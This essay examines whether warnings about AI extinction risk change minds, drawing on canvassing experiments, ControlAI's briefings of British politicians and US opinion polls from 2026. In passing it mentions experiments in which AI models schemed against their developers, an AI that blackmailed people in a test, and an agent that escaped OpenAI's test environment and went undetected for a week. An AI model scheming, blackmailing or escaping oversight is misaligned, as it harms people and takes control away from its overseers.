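Campaigners can also make the opposite error and take signatures as evidence of changed minds. In the AI experiments, most of the extra signatures came from people who had supported the petition before the conversation began. A million signatures on a petition against superintelligence would show that campaigners had found many sympathisers and asked them to sign, but not that anyone had come to think extinction more likely.

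The difference between the climate and AI experiments may lie largely in how they asked people to act. The climate messages described a danger, or the people working on it, and the survey then offered an unrelated chore. The AI talked to each person about one petition or one charity, then invited them to sign or give. Many warnings about extinction resemble the climate messages because they end without a request. If a listener agrees with such a warning and then does nothing, the speaker learns very little, because there was nothing in particular to do.

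## Face to face: doorstep canvassing and briefings for politicians

Someone who delivers a warning in person can find out what the listener already thinks and end by asking for something specific. Political canvassers traditionally recite a script instead, which rarely changes anyone's vote. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments on American general elections. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on people's choice of candidate. But they have also found that one unusual kind of doorstep conversation can change opinions for months.

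### Ten minutes at the door

Campaigners at the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed deep canvassing after California voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008. They went back to neighbourhoods that had supported the ban and asked people why. The resulting method is a conversation of about ten minutes in which the canvasser listens without judging and both people describe a relevant experience.

*Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) tested the method in Miami, where a new law protected transgender people from discrimination. Canvassers first told voters that they might have to decide whether to keep the law, then asked for their opinion and reasons, without praising or criticising the answers. After showing a short video with arguments from both sides, canvassers asked voters about a time when somebody had judged them for being different. Canvassers and voters then discussed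 how that experience might resemble what transgender people go through. Finally, canvassers asked voters whether the conversation had changed their minds.

A voter may say yes at that point only out of politeness, so Broockman and Kalla measured opinions separately. They had invited registered voters by post to take a series of online surveys that seemed unrelated to canvassing. They randomly assigned half of the 1,825 people who completed the first survey to a conversation about transgender people and the other half to a placebo conversation about recycling. Canvassers reached 501 of them, about 27%.

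The researchers used the placebo to identify who would have opened the door. Without it, they would have had to compare everyone the canvassers tried to visit with everyone who got no visit, and most people in the first group would never have had the conversation. A 10-point effect on the 27% who opened the door would have averaged only 2.7 points across the whole group, which is easy to miss.

People who had discussed transgender people rated them about 10 points more warmly, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who had discussed recycling. The difference remained three months later. Support for the law also rose once the survey explained what "transgender" meant. That gain persisted after the researchers showed everyone an opposing advertisement at six weeks.

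Broockman and Kalla had good reason to be careful, because in 2015 they and Peter Aronow had exposed irregularities in the data behind a celebrated study of the same method. *Science* retracted the study.

Kalla and Broockman (2020) then asked which part of the conversation was responsible. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters. In the experiment on unauthorised immigrants, some voters heard only arguments for more generous policies, while others also exchanged stories with the canvasser, for instance about a time when someone had shown them compassion. The arguments alone had no detectable effect, but conversations that included the stories made attitudes less hostile for at least four months.

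The lasting effect was only 0.08 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random voter who exchanged stories would be more favourable than a random voter from the placebo group about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the conversation had no effect. A campaign in a close vote might value that, but most conversations probably changed very little.

### A danger nobody has lived through

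Deep canvassers changed how people felt about a group and what policies they supported, but they didn't ask anyone to believe that an unlikely-sounding event would happen. A voter who hears what an immigrant has been through learns something about immigrants, but canvassers have no first-hand accounts of human extinction to share.

Kalla and Broockman's later research makes this a bigger obstacle. In 2023 they reported that most of the effect seemed to come from hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group, rather than from being asked to recall a similar experience of one's own. A speaker could talk about how it feels to fear for one's children, but that story is about the speaker and would probably bring the same comfort that made Häggström look for other replies.

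A speaker could instead describe a time when a machine did something nobody intended. The story may help listeners understand the argument, but if such an incident would be about as likely whether or not AI will cause extinction, hearing about it shouldn't change their estimate of the risk much. If moving stories raised people's estimates anyway, advocates could use them to persuade people without giving them a reason.

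Listening may carry over to warnings about existential risk better than storytelling does. Doubters who expect to be mocked or lectured have little reason to give their real objections, but they will often share them with a canvasser who asks and doesn't immediately attack the answer. Listening matters less for people like the sceptics in the eight-week debate, who had already explained their objections at length and were still unconvinced.

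Researchers could use the Miami design even without the stories. They could include a question about the probability of extinction among dozens of others in an apparently unrelated survey, have canvassers discuss AI at half the doors and recycling at the rest, and ask the question again months later. That would avoid the main weakness of the Harvard talk, where the speakers themselves asked for the estimates.

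### Asking listeners to say it back

Doctors also get misleading nods. A patient who doesn't follow an explanation may be too embarrassed to admit it, and it's easy to say yes to "Do you understand?" In a technique called teach-back, the doctor asks the patient to repeat the explanation in their own words. The doctor usually presents this as a check on the explanation, with words like "I want to make sure I was clear." If the patient gets it wrong, the doctor explains it differently and asks again.

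In *Closing the Loop*, Schillinger and colleagues (2003) recorded doctors talking to diabetic patients who had difficulty reading medical information. The doctors checked patients' recall or understanding of only 15 of 124 new ideas. Patients whose doctors did check tended to have better control of their blood sugar, though those doctors may have been better in other ways too.

A 2015 randomised trial by Griffey and colleagues avoids that problem. It tested teach-back on about 250 emergency patients with limited health literacy who were about to go home. Those who had to repeat their instructions understood them better, including what medicine to take and when to come back, but they didn't rate their own understanding any higher than the other patients did. Patients' own sense of having understood was a poor guide to whether they had. A 2020 review by Talevski and colleagues found benefits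 in nearly all of 20 studies of teach-back, although the studies varied a good deal in what they measured.

Asking listeners to restate the argument could catch the mistake Karnofsky describes, in which a friend hears that AI will be powerful but misses that it could be disastrous. Another common mistake is to assume that an AI would have to be conscious or evil to deceive people. Correcting either mistake helps listeners understand the claim but doesn't make them believe it. The sceptics in the eight-week debate, for example, could restate their opponents' case very well.

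### Briefing British politicians

Politicians can do more about AI than most people who answer the door, but they usually know little more about it. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, had no contacts in the UK's parliaments when it began briefing their members in late 2024 and asking them to support a public statement. Leticia García Martínez, the adviser who gave most of the briefings, describes the first few months in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Some 80 to 85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for small jobs such as help with a speech. One staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes.

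A briefing lasted about 45 minutes. The team opened with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and a list of its signatories, rather than the bare claim that AI could cause extinction. A politician who heard only the claim would ask how, and a stranger from a campaign group has little authority to answer. Given the list, the politician read down the names, sometimes remarking on a familiar one such as Bill Gates, and then wanted to know why the people building the technology were worried about it.

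The advisers explained that AI is "grown, not built", meaning that engineers train a system without writing out what it will do, so they can't read its inner workings like ordinary computer code. They described experiments in which AI models schemed against their developers. They also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that they are safe before the public uses them.

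An appeal to expert opinion did worst in Grace and Young's poll, but it quoted a low probability, whereas ControlAI showed politicians a list of names. Politicians also need to defend what they say in public, and a list of Nobel laureates gives them something to cite even if it hasn't changed their own view of the danger much.

Some politicians suspected that technology executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. The advisers responded by pointing to scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely, and to employees who had been prepared to give up millions of dollars in shares. One politician assumed that a company's board would stop anything too risky because that was its job. Other listeners were defeatist and asked how governments could manage something this powerful when they couldn't even get videos of suicides off the internet. When somebody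 says only "That won't happen", García Martínez recommends asking questions, because the reason is often a specific belief that the speaker can discuss.

The request at the end became more important as the campaign went on. One politician interrupted an explanation to ask what to do about the problem, adding, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." After that, the adviser mentioned possible next steps earlier in the conversation, García Martínez recounts in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. This change fits the idea of efficacy, and a member of parliament has far more options than a reader of a news article, from asking a minister a question to proposing an amendment.

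### How many signed

By mid-May 2025, the team had briefed just over 70 politicians, and one in three had agreed to support the statement publicly. By February 2026, the team had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to politicians and the rest to their staff, and more than 100 politicians had signed.

lgonza and a coauthor give the fullest count in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. On May 5, 2026, the statement had 125 supporters, with 93 in the two houses at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met went on to sign. Kamal Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, put the total at more than 125 at the end of July. ControlAI also says it has briefed the Prime Minister's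 office.

These figures imply that many supporters signed without having been won over in a briefing. Even if every one of 160 meetings had been with a different politician who had not yet signed, the meetings would have produced

160 × 0.485 ≈ 78 signatures

leaving about 47 of the 125 to come from elsewhere. Some of the meetings were follow-ups or involved only staff, so the true number from elsewhere is probably higher. Emails from constituents account for only five to ten, by lgonza's estimate.

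Briefings also seem to have become more successful. If a third of the first 70 politicians signed, or about 23, then the remaining 90 or so meetings produced about 55 signatures, a rate of roughly 60%. The rise may be partly overstated, because some politicians from the early meetings could have signed much later. The advisers had also had a year and a half to improve their explanation.

### Why a signature is better than a nod

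García Martínez warns that politicians and their staff are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time. So the team paid attention to what people did afterwards, such as signing the statement, introducing a colleague or offering to sponsor an event in Parliament.

The likelihood ratio shows why this is sensible. Suppose that 95% of politicians who are persuaded nod, and so do 90% of those who aren't. A nod is then only 1.06 times as likely from someone who is persuaded. Now suppose that 60% of the persuaded sign, compared with 15% of the rest, so that a signature has a ratio of 4. If 30% of politicians are persuaded overall, then

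- after a nod, the probability that a particular politician is persuaded rises from 30% to 31%
- after a signature, it rises from 30% to 63%

These rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

Politicians take a risk when they sign something, because journalists, opponents and voters can hold them to it. When ControlAI showed a draft to staff and MPs, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 politicians then did. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* advises against opening with extinction when talking to the public, but concedes that it worked with these politicians.

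But a politician who puts the risk of extinction at 0.1% could honestly sign the statement. Its opening sentence reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and chief executives have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. In the rest, signatories praise specialised AI, describe superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and ask the government to keep its promise to regulate the most powerful systems.

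People can do much more than sign and still be unconvinced. SciShow, the science broadcaster Hank Green's show, ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI that drew 1.8 million views. Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes a range of views seriously, but leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

### What the campaign can't show

Nobody has compared the politicians ControlAI briefed with similar politicians it didn't brief. Those who accept an invitation to hear about the dangers of AI are probably more worried to begin with, and some might have signed without a briefing if they had received the statement by email.

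lgonza compares the campaign with eight others, which is useful for judging its speed but can't fill this gap. ControlAI gained 125 supporters in 16 months, a rate of about 94 a year, while Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 a year. On the other hand, the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. ControlAI had roughly half that number of MPs after 16 months, though it started with a much less familiar issue and no influential friends. The post's authors belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI and was founded by some of its staff, a conflict of interest they declare.

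Events may have helped persuade politicians. García Martínez mentions the visible pace of AI development and sexualised deepfakes, which made harm from AI hard for politicians to ignore. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 came too late to explain the 125 signatures collected by May, but it could explain some of what politicians did later.

In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that they were backing a bill introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel and that the government opposed it. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, ControlAI had drafted the bill, and bills of this kind very rarely become law. On November 19, Ben Lake, a Welsh MP whom ControlAI's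 *Campaign Statement* lists as a supporter, was due to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, describes it as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

Asking for a ban goes well beyond the original statement, and leading a debate takes work. Both are better signs of conviction than a signature, but they come from the most committed supporters. Voting against their own party would be a harder test for the other supporters. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how briefed and unbriefed politicians vote.

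ControlAI could get a much better answer by listing 200 politicians it has never met and inviting a random 100 to briefings now and the rest six months later. During those six months, researchers could count how many in each group signed, asked questions about AI or supported amendments. They would need to include those who declined the invitation, so that the groups stayed comparable. The difference might understate the effect, since briefed politicians talk to their colleagues.

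### Waiting for somebody else to go first

García Martínez writes that the earliest signatures were the hardest to get because the first supporters saw more risk in taking a stance, and that support grew steadily from about 10 to between 40 and 50 before it began to spread by itself. Soares met the same reluctance in Washington. Some members of Congress praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in private before it came out, but none would endorse it publicly, according to *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*.

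Private praise might be courtesy to an author. But politicians who sincerely accept the argument could also stay silent, each waiting for others to speak first. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how this works, using riots as his main example. Suppose that 100 politicians all believe the warning and are asked to sign a public statement supporting it. One will sign regardless, another will sign once one person has, another once two have, and so on, until all 100 have signed. If the politician who was waiting for one signature decides to wait for two, only the first politician signs.

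One campaign ends with 100 signatures and the other with one, even though beliefs are the same in both. An advocate who sees only the single signature could wrongly conclude that the argument failed. A sudden rush of supporters may likewise mean that signing has become safer, not that the argument has become more convincing. Politicians might still reasonably treat a colleague's signature as evidence if they think the colleague looked into the matter carefully.

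### Embarrassment and confidence

Soares advises speakers to treat the danger as obvious and serious. He blames many advocates for making the subject seem riskier to discuss than it is. If a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, he argues, the listener learns that the belief is shameful.

He describes a dinner with an elected official at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest warning was that future AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that his own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence could start wiping people out in as little as three years. The story shows that timid speakers can underestimate their audience, but since the official was already worried, it isn't evidence that boldness persuades anyone.

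Soares also cites the praise his book received. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. He acknowledges that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and that few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied. Nobody asked the people who praised the book what they had believed before reading it.

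His other main example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction. One of them took the veto as proof that the bill was already too controversial. Soares thought the bill had failed to convey the danger, since people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to ask companies for annual reports. He acknowledges that the veto fits both theories, which makes it little or no evidence for one over the other.

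One commenter agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so. The listener may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and will find it harder to say "actually that's not obvious". The commenter, who had been criticised for giving a talk this way, recommended that speakers instead show confidence by being visibly untroubled by disagreement.

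Research on conversation gives this objection some support. If people already find it awkward to disagree, as Pomerantz's work suggests, a speaker who treats the claim as beyond dispute makes disagreeing more awkward. More listeners may nod, and the speaker will think the approach is working.

Soares replied that he doesn't want anyone to condescend or pretend something is obvious. By courage he means naming the problem one actually worries about, and a speaker can do that while telling a senator "you don't have to agree with me". Another commenter noticed that his examples of good phrasing mostly state the speaker's own view, while the bad ones tell listeners what they ought to accept. The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to, because a speaker can say "I think this could kill everyone" without hesitation and then sincerely ask why the listener doesn't think so.

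Soares particularly dislikes it when people who think the chance of extinction is large argue that even a tiny chance deserves attention because the stakes are so high. One commenter pointed out that people hear this sort of argument regularly and have learned to ignore it. The argument also misleads listeners about what the speaker believes.

### Starting from something that has happened

The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* gives gentler advice. It suggests beginning with shared values, such as wanting technology to work as intended, and pointing to real incidents, including deepfake fraud and an AI that blackmailed people in a test. It also recommends listening first, because a worry about unemployment may turn out to be a worry about losing control of one's life. It advises speakers to avoid jargon and exaggeration, and to mention something the listener can do, such as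 writing to a representative.

Engagious's tests support using real incidents, since people took future dangers more seriously after hearing about the Hugging Face attack. But the Center for AI Safety calls it "a small step" from present incidents to far more capable systems with higher stakes, and many sceptics reject that step because they doubt that such systems would want to kill everyone or be able to. A speaker who talks only about deepfakes doesn't address those doubts.

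Soares would add that listeners notice when a speaker talks about a lesser problem than the one the speaker is worried about. The two approaches are compatible if the speaker states the real worry early and then uses an incident as evidence for it.

Jeffrey Ladish used to work at Anthropic and now runs a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control. He told an audience in Berkeley that he introduces himself to strangers in bars and airports as an AI researcher and says "I think we might all die." According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he finds that they want to hear more. Their curiosity is useful, but he can't tell from it whether they believe him.

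### A sample conversation

Nobody has tested the following conversation. It combines the parts of these methods that seem most likely to distinguish people who have changed their minds from people who are only being polite.

Priya's neighbour Tom asks why she has been going to meetings about AI. She tells him she thinks there is perhaps a 15% chance that AI will kill everyone, and that plenty of sensible people disagree. Then she asks what number he would give. Tom says 2%. She doesn't argue, but asks why it isn't zero, and he says the people running the companies seem nervous.

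Priya explains that companies train these systems without fully understanding them, and that a much more capable one might pursue a goal nobody intended. She mentions the agent that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July. "I'm not sure I explained that well," she says. "How would you put it to someone else?" Tom says she thinks a robot will start to hate people. She tells him it could harm people without hating them, if they were in the way of its goal. He tries again and gets it right.

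She asks for the strongest reason to think she is wrong. Tom says somebody would notice and switch it off. Priya admits that this is partly what happened in July, when Hugging Face detected the agent and contained it. But Ahmed reports that the agent had been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised, and she worries about a system that is better at hiding. Tom thinks about it and says he might go up to 3%, but he still expects people to catch it in time.

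His odds have gone from 2 to 98 to 3 to 97, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Priya could easily have missed such a small change if she had only asked whether he agreed with her. She accepts his number and asks whether, at 3%, he would email his MP to support compulsory outside testing of the most powerful AI systems, and whether he would have at 2%. Tom says yes to both, so if he sends the email, she shouldn't count it as proof that she changed his mind.

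A month later, she asks him for the number again.

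## American opinion after the warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 the American public heard much more prominent warnings of the kind Priya gave Tom. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate that the risk of extinction within a decade was above 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, then called on the leading companies to cooperate on slowing down, and that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

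A resignation is hard to dismiss as advertising, while Hubinger's number gave a reason to worry only to people whose own estimate was lower.

### What people told pollsters

Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15. It asked how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called it "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate. These groups total 63%, which news reports rounded up to two-thirds. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none. About half thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

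CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow development but not stop it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 18 to 21 poll for The Economist in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Both questions include dangers far smaller than extinction.

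The highest figure, 73%, came from Quinnipiac University, which interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27. Its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

It would be easy to set that 73% beside a much lower number from the early summer and conclude that the warnings had converted half the country. From May 29 to June 3, the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters, and Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. But the questions were different. In shortened form, they were:

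| Question | Dates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Is extinction because of AI likely? | May 29–June 3 | 27% |
| Is the risk that AI could destroy humanity significant or almost certain? | September 13–15 | 37% |
| Is that risk at least moderate? | September 13–15 | 63% |
| Are you at least somewhat concerned that AI could potentially threaten human survival? | September 24–27 | 73% |

The share rises as the question commits people to less. The second and third rows differ by 26 points, even though they come from the same people in the same survey. Somebody who puts the risk at 1% could consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the last. One of the sceptics in the eight-week debate called 1% a high risk. People's tendency to agree with survey statements may also have inflated the last figure.

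Some of the people who were concerned had human misuse of AI in mind rather than a rogue AI. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

### The same question asked twice

Pollsters can tell whether beliefs have changed only by repeating a question in the same words, but Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare.

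Quinnipiac asked Americans the same question before and after the warnings. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the opposite, little changed from March. Two polls of about 1,200 people can miss a shift of up to about four points, and a person can come to fear extinction without expecting AI to harm their daily life. Still, this is the best direct comparison, and it doesn't show a large change in public opinion.

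Other repeated questions show that unease was growing well before then. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% to 74%, and the share who said the people leading AI development didn't represent their interests rose from 37% to 47% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), based on a survey in late June, found that concern about AI in daily life had grown over the years.

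YouGov has the most relevant series, because it asks how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026:

| | 2023 | 2026 | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 |

Some or all of the rise in concern among liberals may have come before Coxon resigned. Concern also didn't climb steadily. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults, with closely matching wording, in which 36% were concerned. That is a smaller share than among either liberals or conservatives in 2023. By June 2025, YouGov found that 43% were concerned.

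A slight change of wording can make polls in such a series hard to compare. In early 2026, YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were. That group should include everyone who fears AI will do so, plus people who fear only nuclear weapons or engineered viruses, yet it is smaller than the 43% who had named AI the previous June. Opinion may have shifted in between, or people may react more strongly when a question mentions AI, so the two polls don't establish that concern about AI fell.

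### Why only liberals became more worried

If arguments had persuaded people, both liberals and conservatives should probably have become more worried. Conservatives could have heard fewer of the arguments or trusted the speakers less, but in 2023 they were, if anything, the more worried group. News has the same problem as an explanation, because ChatGPT's successors improved for everybody. Still, liberals and conservatives follow different outlets and may have read very different accounts of what the systems did.

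Party alignment explains the split more easily. President Trump has played down fears about AI and resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would gain from it. That gives conservatives who trust him some reason to worry less and liberals who distrust him some reason to worry more. If so, many people on both sides took their view from politicians they like or dislike, and may have learned nothing new about AI.

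Democrats may also be gloomier in general while Trump is president. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reports that Democrats attached more importance than Republicans to most issues in Gallup's October survey. Even when YouGov asked about "a technology" without mentioning AI, more Democrats (46%) than Republicans (37%) were concerned.

Party explains less about Americans' views on extinction than about their views on AI policy. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC from September 24 to 28. In it, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, a gap of 22 points. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. The two groups were equally likely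 to call it almost certain. If people were merely repeating their party's position, Trump voters should have been much less likely to say that.

By the autumn, neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, describes a New York Times/Siena poll in which slightly more voters trusted Republicans than Democrats to handle AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

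Party alignment probably accounts for a good part of the liberals' 19 points, but nobody can say how much. YouGov also surveys different people each time, so its figures can't show whether any particular liberal changed their mind. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and record what they heard about AI and how they voted.

### Extinction as a low priority

Naming AI as one of the country's main problems is only slightly harder than expressing concern, but it forces people to rank AI against their other concerns. In The Argument's early-summer poll, 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

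Those figures allow a further calculation. If 27% thought extinction likely and 25% did so without ranking AI, then about 2% did both, and the other 4% who ranked AI didn't expect extinction. The share who ranked AI in the top two was therefore

2 / 27 ≈ 7% among voters who thought extinction likely

4 / 73 ≈ 5% among everyone else

Both figures are approximate because of rounding, but they are very close. Voters who said AI would probably end humanity were barely more likely than other voters to treat it as a priority.

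EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults taken from October 8 to 12, after the warnings. In it, 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote, well behind the economy (85%), the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). Respondents could name as many issues as they liked, and on average they named more than three of these five, so the 35% doesn't establish a huge jump from results where people could choose only two. Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) describes the same priorities among voters in both parties.

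People who ranked the issue low may still have been sincere about extinction. Voters may rank an issue by what they expect politicians to do about it, and 39% of Americans trusted neither party on AI. They are also reminded of grocery prices every week, but hear about extinction mostly when somebody resigns.

### A pause and its price

Campaigners often cite the large majorities for slowing AI down, but what those majorities show depends on what people think they would give up. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". That wording makes slower development sound like a drawback, but in the AP-NORC poll taken the same week, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and for them slower development is a benefit.

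Politico's question came closer to a real trade-off. People chose between pausing because AI is already "good enough" and continuing because more advanced AI could bring significant benefits. Under those terms, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Since 63% had seen at least a moderate risk to humanity, at least

63 − 48 = 15%

of all respondents saw that risk and didn't choose the pause. That is about a quarter of those who saw it. They may have doubted that a pause would work, perhaps because other countries wouldn't join, so they weren't necessarily humouring the pollster. And "significant benefits" is still vague. A harder question would name a cost that the respondent would feel, such as a smaller pension or a later cancer drug, or would say that China might take the lead.

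Much of this support is older than the warnings. Reuters and Ipsos reported in October that most voters wanted new rules and thought Trump and Congress weren't taking the risks of AI seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026). But a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 American adults that ended on April 2 had already found that 75% wanted AI to be more regulated, including 48% who wanted it much more regulated.

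### Votes, money and letters

Four days before Americans voted on November 3, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. But that opposition was hard to express with a vote. Candidates differed on dozens of subjects, and a voter who trusted neither party on AI had no obvious way to show concern about it. Election results can't distinguish that voter from one who never thought about AI.

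*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres became prominent in several major races. Quinnipiac found that 72% of Americans opposed having one in their community. In Gallup's survey of registered voters from October 1 to 19, 30% called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote for Congress, while 47% said the same of Iran. This is the best sign that something about AI affected how people voted, but residents have local reasons to object that are unrelated to superintelligence.

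Campaign spending is better evidence of donors' views than of the public's. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who wanted strict AI rules. A rise in total campaign spending on AI could therefore mean that opponents of regulation had become more worried about losing.

Letters and calls to Congress would be a better measure, because people choose the subject and make the effort to get in touch. Raw totals can mislead here too, since one campaign group can produce thousands of identical emails in an afternoon. A researcher would want to count only messages that people wrote themselves, separate those about extinction from those about jobs or data centres, and compare the weeks before and after Coxon's resignation.

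Politicians acted in the same month. On September 29, AI companies made voluntary commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but it hasn't become law. The timing doesn't show whether public opinion or the wording of any warning influenced either step.

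### Why worried people keep using chatbots

A sceptic might ask why people who fear that AI will kill them keep using it. In YouGov's spring survey, 18% of Americans used AI tools at least daily and only 26% never did. In the AP-NORC poll, 10% had used AI to decide whom to vote for or planned to.

The objection would be a good one if quitting made the user safer. Someone who believes that a volcano is about to erupt and stays in the village below it is ignoring a danger they could escape by leaving. A person who gives up chatbots faces almost exactly the same risk of extinction as before. Suppose a user thinks there is a 15% chance that AI will kill everyone. Suppose also that a billion people use chatbots, that the risk would halve if they all stopped, and that each user contributes equally. One person's quitting would then lower the risk by

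0.075 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.000000000075

or about 1 in 13 billion. In return, the user loses a tool that may save them an hour a day. Somebody could be entirely convinced of the danger and keep the subscription.

For someone who cares equally about all eight billion people, however, the sum comes to 0.6 of an expected life, which would be a decent reason to quit. But the assumptions are generous, because companies also raise money from investors and may build the same system with one customer fewer. Few people choose an app by this kind of calculation.

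So learning that someone still uses chatbots should hardly change an estimate of whether they accept the warning. Suppose 70% of people who accept the warning use chatbots, compared with 75% of people who don't accept it. The likelihood ratio is 0.70 / 0.75, or about 0.93. If 30% of people accept the warning, learning that someone uses a chatbot lowers the probability that they accept it from 30% to about 29%.

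Americans' worry about AI may be connected to how much they use it. In March 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of very liberal Americans had tried AI, compared with 61% of very conservative ones, but only 18% of the very liberal used it regularly, compared with 28% of the very conservative. Liberals were also the group whose concern about extinction had grown. They may use AI less because they dislike what it does to artists or the climate, or because they dislike the people who sell it, so the pattern is weak evidence that worry about extinction affects use.

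A choice that benefits the individual only if the belief is true would be far more revealing. For example, a person who is almost certain that humanity will be gone in ten years has little reason to save for retirement. In 1986 the economist Joel Slemrod reported that Americans had saved less in years when the threat of nuclear war seemed greater, although much else changed between those years. Researchers could check whether the 17% who told Politico's pollsters that the destruction of humanity was almost certain save less than similar people who called the risk small. If they save just as much, either they expect the end much later or they said "almost certain" to express alarm.

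### Agreement that changes little, or action that comes later

The figures so far fit two interpretations. The first is that Americans readily agree that AI could end humanity, but agreeing has little effect on what they do. The second is that people's beliefs change first, and they act once they see something they can do or the danger affects them personally.

Jain prefers something like the second, and compares AI with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it in 2022 and opinions that had seemed idle suddenly mattered. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to make opinions about AI matter in the same way.

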